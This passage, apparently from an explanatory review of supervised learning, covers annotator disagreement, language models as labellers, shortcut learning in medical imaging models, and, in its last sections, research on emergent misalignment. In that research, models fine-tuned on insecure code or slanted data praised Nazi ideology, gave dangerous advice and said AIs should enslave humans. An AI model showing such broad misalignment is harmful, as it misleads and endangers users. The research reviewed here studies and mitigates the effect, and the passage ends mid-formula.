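| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.55 |

Soft labels improved accuracy by about one point, less than mixup did, but their advantage was clearer in calibration. Drawing one vote at random works as well as using the vote shares because the expected loss is the same. In the 6–4 example, the network is trained on "offensive" in 60% of passes and "not offensive" in 40%, so the loss averages out to the soft-label loss. But the labels have to keep changing. When the researchers held each drawn vote fixed for 50 passes, the loss against the human votes rose from 0.50 to 0.67. This fits the earlier theory that a network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same but not one that changes at every step.

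The gains have been smaller for comments than for pictures. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately, with one output per annotator. All three methods predicted the majority label about equally well, scoring between 0.751 and 0.755 out of 1. The predicted share of "sexist" votes was off by an average of 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate labels for each annotator.

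Soft labels mostly brought the predictions closer to the votes on comments that divided the annotators and further from the votes on unanimous ones. The same pattern would appear if the models had become less certain about everything. None of the models reliably identified which comments people disagreed about. Given one divisive comment and one unanimous comment, the best model picked out the divisive one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

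Part of the difficulty may be that three votes measure disagreement poorly. If 60% of people would call a comment sexist, three annotators will still be unanimous 28% of the time, and the comment will look clear-cut. CIFAR-10H, with 51 votes per image, hardly has this problem.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had at least three annotators check each of 1,482 tweets for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. In preliminary experiments, soft labels worked better than majority labels, especially on the tweets that annotators disagreed on most. They attribute some of the disagreement to inconsistent work on a complicated task and some to real differences in what readers inferred.

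Votes can also help test a model. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) weighted each mistake by how lopsided the vote was, so a mistake on a comment with a 10–0 vote counted about seven times as much as one on a comment with a 6–4 vote. A simple classifier of toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3%, but only 1.8% after weighting, because most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided annotators. Using the same weights in training gave no consistent benefit.

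### Labels written by language models

Many researchers now have language models label text, often with the same instructions they would give to people. Nakamura and colleagues compared human and model labels on 14 political science tasks, each with 100 texts. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 language models labelled the same texts.

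In the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with them. In the other seven, the humans' agreement was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was 0.29 to 0.44. On one task, judging whether language was emotive, the humans agreed no more than expected by chance. Online workers given the same instructions agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. The comparison may favour the models somewhat, because the humans had no training in the tasks and the researchers drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5.

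The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as the humans did. Two models picked at random gave different answers about 8% of the time when the humans were unanimous and about 24% of the time when the humans disagreed.

Bazaid and Zubiaga got a less encouraging result from a single model, GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked it how many of the three annotators had called each comment sexist. Its answers mostly identified divisive comments no better than the classifier based on word frequencies did. Disagreement among 13 different models may be a better signal than one model's estimate. Disagreement among models may also be higher on average for divisive texts and still be a poor guide to whether a particular text is divisive.

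GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the majority label slightly better than the trained Arabic models on the combined test set. But it labelled too many comments sexist, even though it had been given the annotators' definition of sexism. Of 89 false positives that the Arabic models avoided, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 not sexist. A classifier trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's labels would probably learn to flag such comments too.

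A model's probabilities contain more information than its single best answer. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three language models for the probability of each category and compared these probabilities with people's votes. For news sentences with five human judgements each, the distance between the two distributions (zero if they are identical) was 0.13 to 0.16 using the full probabilities and 0.26 to 0.30 using the top answer alone. Some improvement was to be expected, since a single answer cannot match a split vote. But among sentences that a model labelled "factual", those with a higher probability also generally had a larger share of human votes for "factual".

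Larger models do not always match human vote shares better. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models on 300 TikTok posts. On questions that divided people, such as whether a post was intolerant, a medium-sized Gemma model matched the human vote shares at least as well as the largest one in five of six comparisons. In the Qwen family, the largest model did best in four of six.

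Language models used as annotators may also disagree with each other too little. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of items in a safety dataset, and cites earlier findings that people disagree more than models on such tasks. A developer who replaced ten people with ten models could therefore get soft labels that make a question look more settled than it is.

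### Which tasks suit which view

It is reasonable to assume that handwritten digits, most photographs of objects and facts that someone could check have a single true answer. Disagreement then mostly means that an item is unclear or an annotator careless, so it makes sense to estimate the annotators' reliability and combine their votes. Careful people may never agree on offensiveness, sentiment and similar judgements, and Chew and colleagues recommend keeping the individual votes for these. Many tasks fall in between. A blurred photograph has a true answer, but if the image doesn't contain enough information to determine it, the vote shares are a better training target than a single label treated as certain.

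Unclear instructions cause disagreement under either view, and better ones can reduce it. But higher agreement does not always mean better labels. Nakamura and colleagues point out that annotators would agree almost perfectly if they followed a rule such as counting a keyword, but their labels would often fail to measure the concept the researchers care about.

Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that their labels are right. Chew and colleagues note that two annotators may agree because they learned from the same examples or because they share a rule of thumb, such as judging that one sentence follows from another because it repeats the same words. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't guard against this, because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently.

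Suppose five annotators label 1,000 photographs of 450 adult cattle, 50 calves and 500 deer. Four of them label every calf "deer" and everything else correctly, while the fifth gets every picture right. The method labels the calves as deer, rates the first four annotators as perfect, and estimates that the fifth mislabels 9% of deer (50 out of 550). Adding annotators who make the same mistake would strengthen the wrong conclusion. Finding the mistake requires information other than the labels, such as a record of which animals were photographed.

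## Field studies of models in medicine and other practical use

Medical researchers also test models on records from other hospitals, because a test on held-back records can't reveal that a model relies on an unintended cue if those records share the cue with the training data. Researchers don't plant cues or corrupt labels in these studies, so the results show what models learn from the data developers actually have.

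### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard convolutional network on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each version on new patients. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

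| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital models did worse at the other large hospital than at their own. Their scores were also lower in Indiana, but chance could explain those differences.

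The highest AUC, 0.931, is misleading. The model trained on both hospitals' images reached it on the pooled images, but scored only 0.733 on one hospital's images and 0.805 on the other's. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%). In the pooled data, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ranked the test images this way and got 0.861.

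Networks can easily tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it misidentified 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. In a typical NIH image, 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The network therefore didn't need the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left or right, which vary in style between hospitals.

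To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates affected what the networks learned, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
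|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals, but that advantage disappeared in Indiana. It is less certain whether unequal pneumonia rates made the networks worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from 0.55 to 0.73 for the lowest score and from 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced set.

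Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

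### Why a drop has several explanations

The engineered sets isolate one cause, but ordinary comparisons between hospitals rarely do. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used. The NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, which could be due to sicker patients, different machines or the looser labelling standard. Zech and colleagues lacked the patient details needed to determine which.

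A model trained on noisy labels might even score higher at a new hospital if a physician has picked out clear cases for the test collection there.

A model's performance can drop even when the hospital stays the same. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays from the collection used to train it, which ended in February 2021. The AUC was 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which continued until January 2022. Patients, treatments and the reasons for taking an X-ray may all have changed in the meantime.

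Some models perform about as well on data from new places as on their original test data. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* reports on a model that sorts images of the larynx into low and high risk. Its AUC was 0.89 on its own test set, 0.85 on images from Greece and 0.88 on images from Spain. Neither drop was statistically significant.

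### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020).

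DeGrave and colleagues recreated these models with 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset in which both kinds of image came from one region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts. The models had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on. When tested on the other dataset, both sets of models, including the one trained on the more uniform Spanish data, lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70.

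The researchers then checked other explanations. Simpler models showed the same gap, and so did models tested with a stricter label that counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

Heat maps of the trained networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, arrows and the corners of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to one half. For the positive image, the log-odds fell from 10.0 to 4.4, which is still a probability of about 99%. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size, none of 1,000 swaps lowered the positive image's score by as much, and only four raised the negative image's score by as much.

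Testing a model at an outside hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. In both datasets, positive and negative images differed in how the patients were positioned, so some of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76 may also have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital. It would be useless in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung don't have a tube yet.

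These experiments show what the networks learned, but they don't show that patients were harmed. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

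### Editing one finding at a time

If a heat map highlights part of a lung that contains both fluid and a tumour, it doesn't show which of them the model is responding to, or how much the diagnosis depends on either. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, cite a more basic problem. In some tests, heat maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Such a map may mostly show where the edges in the picture are.

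Editing an image, for example by exchanging markers, is an experiment on the model. The researcher changes only one thing in the input and measures how much the model's output changes. If nothing else in the image has changed, the edit must have caused the difference.

RoentMod uses an image generator to add medical findings to real chest X-rays. It follows a short instruction, such as a request for a mass in the upper right lung. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For six findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and a hernia, the requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped two other findings that the program added less reliably.

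They then took X-rays with no recorded findings, added one finding at a time and ran four existing diagnostic models on the results. Every model changed its predictions for findings other than the one added. Adding fluid to the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for a hernia. In ElixrB, a large general-purpose X-ray model, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs typically rose by 58 to 75 percentile points after unrelated edits. Ark+, another large model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points.

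Cooke and colleagues' explanation is that sick people often have several conditions at once, so in the training data any sign of illness helps predict the others. This shortcut would improve a model's score on a test on ordinary patients.

However, the edits often added an enlarged heart that nobody had requested. It appeared in 35% to 50% of the edited images for most findings, and in 92% of those with added fluid. A model that then reports an enlarged heart may be right. The hernia result is better evidence, because the radiologists rarely saw unrequested conditions that were medically unrelated. The generator may also leave traces too faint for people to see. Percentiles can exaggerate an effect, because a prediction for a rare condition could climb many places in the ranking while its probability rose only from 0.1% to 0.5%.

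The researchers also trained a model on real NIH X-rays together with edited versions of them. Its AUC for hernias was 0.92 on NIH patients and 0.90 at a Spanish hospital, compared with 0.82 and 0.78 for a similar model trained only on real NIH images. Its AUC for lung masses at the Spanish hospital was slightly lower than the other model's. Every edited image contained exactly one requested finding, and the new model learned that pattern too, so it tended to underestimate one condition when another was present.

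### Searching the records before training

Editing requires guessing which cue to change. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called G-AUDIT that ranks the candidates before anyone trains a diagnostic model. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, it estimates utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a program can infer the attribute from the input. An attribute needs both to serve as a shortcut. A hospital's name might predict the disease, but an image model can't use it unless something in the image reveals the hospital.

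In a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the attributes that combined the two most strongly were the year and the original height and width of the image, ahead of age, sex and skin colour. The researchers had first resized and cropped all the images to the same resolution, but traces of the original size remained. Size and year probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, explains how this can happen when a dataset combines images from a cancer clinic and a general one. Cancer specialists often photograph a lesion next to a ruler, so a model can learn to associate rulers and a certain quality of camera with cancer. That association may fail when a patient uses a smartphone.

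Drenkow and colleagues used an artificial attribute of similar utility to estimate that a model relying fully on such a cue could lose about 0.2 in AUC when the cue stopped working. This is a worst-case estimate, not a measurement of any model in use.

They also examined 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. Missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, made up many of the most detectable attributes. These gaps can reflect what staff chose to measure as well as how ill the patient was.

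As with the codes on the scanned documents, a trained model doesn't necessarily use a cue that predicts the label, so the ranking only identifies cues it might use. The same caution applies to tools that search a model's internal activity. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detection methods to the output of several image encoders on two collections of chest X-rays, looking for traces of sex, age and race. Three of the methods gave false positives on artificial data that contained no such trace. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in one collection and two or three in the other.

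### Labels that depend on care and spending

All these methods look for an unwanted cue in the input. They offer little protection when the label itself measures the wrong thing.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a now well-known example from an earlier project. The project had tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A program trained on the records learned that patients with asthma were at *lower* risk. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

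Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care, and that 20% of patients with asthma would die under the same care. Intensive care cuts the second figure to 5%, and every patient with asthma receives it. The recorded death rates are then 10% and 5%, and the loss is lowest when the model outputs those numbers. More patients or a more flexible model would only bring its output closer to 5% for patients with asthma, and a test at another hospital with the same admission policy would confirm that figure. Deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home requires the 20% figure, which can't be recovered from the records without further assumptions because no patient with asthma received ordinary care.

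D'Amour and colleagues cite Caruana's work as an example of a structural failure, like the network that relied on surgical ink. The link between asthma and survival would hold as long as patients with asthma kept receiving the extra care, but would no longer hold once a hospital acted on the model and stopped providing that care.

The second case is a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

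A model that predicted costs perfectly would have the same fault. For example, one patient might receive $10,000 of care a year while another, who is equally ill but has more trouble getting appointments, receives $7,000. If the model predicts both figures correctly and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first patient gets help. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't change this, because the second patient's past bills are lower too.

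*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* classes the study as a case of both selection bias and proxy bias. Selection bias comes from an unrepresentative sample, so better sampling can correct it. But a representative sample of American patients would still contain the gap in spending, so the developers would need a different label, such as a direct measure of health. Even a count of diagnosed illnesses would be imperfect, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

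### Models that differ only by chance

In the asthma and cost examples, every model that fits the labels well makes the same mistake. In other cases, the outcome depends partly on chance. In the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that researchers often publish instructions for building a model instead of the model itself, and that following those instructions can produce a range of models because training is partly random.

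D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. On a camera type absent from the training data, the networks' AUCs varied more than on the standard test, and the smaller number of test images did not easily explain the difference. Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

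The evidence from ten networks for classifying skin conditions was weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but small samples could explain this for most types. The exception was one of the darker types, with 798 images, and the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, combining five random seeds for pretraining with 20 for fine-tuning. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared sentences about a doctor, a nurse and other workers with sentences about "a man" or "a woman". The similarity scores correlated with the real share of women in each profession at 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. Versions with weak gender associations were about as accurate as the rest, so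 the task didn't require those associations.

They also studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, trained on data from 703,782 patients. The records include blood test results, when staff ordered each test, and which other tests they ordered with it. The timing and combination of tests partly reflect a hospital's routines, which vary between hospitals and change over time. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and all of them performed about equally well on the standard test. But how much a version relied on the routines depended on the arbitrary choice of seed and network design.

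A drop in performance between hospitals could also come from an unlucky random seed rather than a weakness of the method, and testing only one trained network doesn't show which is the cause. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that such results describe individual trained models, not the design or the training method. A hospital that retrains a model it has already checked would therefore need to check it again, even if the data and instructions are the same.

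## Experiments on language models trained on example answers and preferences

The medical models gave a score or chose a category, so each label recorded one fact about a patient. Developers of chatbots also use supervised learning, but there a label can be several paragraphs long. In supervised fine-tuning, the input is a prompt, such as a user's question, and the label is an example answer. The loss is the cross-entropy added up over the words of that answer:

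loss = −[ln *P*(word 1 | prompt) + ln *P*(word 2 | prompt, word 1) + …] = −ln *P*(answer | prompt).

A language model starts fine-tuning with many concepts it has learned from ordinary text, including tones of voice, political views and kinds of speaker. Training can strengthen any of them that makes the example answers more probable. If every answer recommends a cheap restaurant, the answers could come from someone who likes simple food or someone who is careful with money. Both would recommend the same restaurants, but they would give different advice about holidays.

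### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which dates from February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

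The researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were. By this measure 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and close to zero for some weaker ones. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

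Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment. In another control, the researchers kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned either. The labels were the same and only the inputs differed, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent matters, because giving flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it suggests malice.

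The effect also appeared when models were trained on number sequences instead of code. The researchers had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, then removed the instruction and trained new models on the sequences, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. These models gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Removing the suspicious numbers may not be enough to prevent this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that sequences from a misaligned model could still make another model misaligned after every sequence containing a number with known bad associations was deleted.

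All the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, including some models that had seemed unaffected. A test that uses only ordinary questions can therefore miss this misalignment.

### Outdated bird names

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported a similar effect from answers that were not harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for the name of a bird species and the answer was an obsolete 19th-century name. The model then often behaved as if it were in the 19th century. In its answers, the United States had 38 states and the electrical telegraph was a major recent invention.

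Other small datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave pro-Israel answers to political questions. In that model, features related to Israel in general became more active, but features for Israeli food did not.

### Slanted answers about economics

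In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used training answers that a company might plausibly choose. Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. The researchers judged the answers factually defensible, and OpenAI's moderation accepted them as training data.

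They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the models about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and holidays. A judge model placed every answer on a political scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the original model, where positive numbers mean a shift to the left.

| Training answers | Number of answers | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
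| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

Three other judge models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave nearly the same pattern. Answers on neutral subjects such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed. The shift was smaller in Gemma-3, an open model (+0.09 and −0.04). On a standard set of opinion-survey questions, which needs no judge, the score moved only from +0.05 for the original model to +0.07 and +0.01.

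Graham and colleagues also gave the original model five of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. This reproduced most of the slant on economics, but on other subjects it usually moved the answers much less in the same direction. Mixing the slanted answers with an equal number of ordinary ones reduced the effect of fine-tuning without removing it. The left-leaning model's answers still shifted significantly in all ten political and social categories, and the right-leaning model's in two.

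The slant is a property of the whole set, so none of these answers is a label error in the usual sense. A reviewer who checked each one for accuracy would have approved it.

### A persona feature inside the model

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a representation of a bad character that the model learned in pretraining. The main evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). The team began by showing that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

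Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. To test for cause and effect, they added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o's activity or subtracted it from a misaligned model's.

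Ten features had the strongest effect. The most important one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the models still passed the misalignment test at that level.

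The feature explains only part of the model's behavior. Strengthening it led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors. Different training sets also activated different combinations of features. The experiment doesn't explain why training strengthens a general persona when a narrow habit of writing bad code would fit the examples just as well.

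### A character that fits the answers

The bird-name study offers an answer to that question, in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a character after seeing the training answers is proportional to

*P*(character) × *P*(answers | character).

Suppose a modern assistant would give an outdated bird name one time in ten. The 208 answers are then 10²⁰⁸ times less probable from that assistant than from a speaker who always uses the old names, so training moves the model away from the modern assistant. But a 19th-century speaker and a modern assistant that uses old names *only for birds* predict the answers equally well. If the 19th-century speaker was a thousand times more probable at the start, it is still a thousand times more probable after all 208 examples. The choice between them depends entirely on how probable each was before this training, and the model's pretraining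 text contained many 19th-century writers and probably no modern ones who used old names only for birds.

Something in fine-tuning may act like a preference for the broader character, although fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule. Betley, Cocola and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with harmful medical advice, in which models that were misaligned only about medicine needed larger weights than broadly misaligned models to fit the training data equally well. This resembles largest-margin theory, in which training ends up with the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The researchers describe their account as an after-the-fact explanation, and they have no general method for predicting how a new dataset will change a model.

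Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested the importance of character more directly. They paired questions about health, careers and cars with either incorrect advice or answers in the style of an evil character. In two open models, the evil answers caused much more misalignment on other subjects than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Only the incorrect advice lowered scores on a general knowledge test, so damage to the model's knowledge does not explain the misalignment. However, the evil answers openly showed harmful intent, so it is less surprising that the models learned it. The result may also depend on the model, since Wang and colleagues had found that incorrect advice was enough to misalign GPT-4o.

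The economics experiments support this account only in part. A model trained to admire classical music in a professor's tone moved to the right on some subjects and to the left on the environment, as a particular kind of person might. But the right-leaning economics model also became more extreme on questions designed to draw out *far-left* views, where its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Training also changed the models' choices between literal directions, such as turning left or right at a fork in the road. The share of choices such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" went from 47% to about 54% after right-leaning training and to about 41% after left-leaning training. Political views don't give a reason to prefer one literal direction over another, so some of the shift probably comes from associations between words. Graham and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

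### Training dynamics and forgetting

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its earlier training. Developers teach a chatbot to be polite and safe late in training, and the new examples may do nothing to maintain that behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the process in its subtitle as an erosion of safety alignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment increased steadily in most of their training runs as the loss on the training answers fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that fitted the answers equally well and was clearly less misaligned.

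If fine-tuning brings back behaviour from before safety training, a misaligned model should do worst on the questions where the pretrained model also did badly. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' scores on individual questions, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. They also trained models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer website. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, which is easier to explain if the model forgot its safety training than if it adopted an evil character.

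Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues trained a base model, which had no safety training to forget, and it also became misaligned. In their tests, insecure code was sometimes hard to distinguish from a hostile answer, but Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. They also found that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. If the earlier training had been erased, so few examples could hardly have replaced it. Forgetting also doesn't explain why a model would answer as if it were the 19th century.

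These explanations are partly compatible. A feature such as the toxic persona could be how a model represents an inferred character, and the amount of training could determine how strongly that character shows. Forgetting may matter most when the training answers are unlike anything the chatbot would normally write.

### Inoculation prompting

The control with a harmless reason for insecure code suggests a way to prevent the effect, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tune the model on prompts that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

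In the simplest example, the training answers to maths questions were all in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned to use both. When every training prompt began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

This can work because the instruction reduces the prediction error. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The error falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training puts little pressure on the model to make Spanish more likely in general. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model has to learn them. This is similar to gradient starvation, except that the developer deliberately supplies the feature that dominates the prediction.

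To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. A specific instruction, that the model's code often has subtle errors, also worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention errors failed. This shows that the instruction's meaning matters, not merely its presence.

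Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured the side effects of inoculating instructions in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on evil answers written in capitals. It was supposed to keep the capitals, which were harmless. After this training, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for evil behaviour. Drawing at random from three inoculating instructions reduced the score to 31.5, but also reduced the use of capitals from 99% to 55%. A single fixed instruction prevented the evil behaviour almost completely but also blocked the capitals.

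Inoculation does much less for a trait the model already has. In one comparison, further training with a single instruction lowered an existing evil score of 34.3 by only 8.7 points. The trait can also return, as Tan and colleagues found when some later prompts about writing code still drew misaligned answers from inoculated models. The greatest limitation may be that a developer has to name the unwanted trait in advance, and few people would have predicted that training on a list of bird names could make a model answer as if it were in the 19th century.

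### The "explaining away" formula

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put inoculation and several related methods into one formula. It applies to training in which each answer *y* to a prompt *x* earns a score, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and the model is penalised for moving far from its starting point. If *P*₀ is the model before training, the best model after training is

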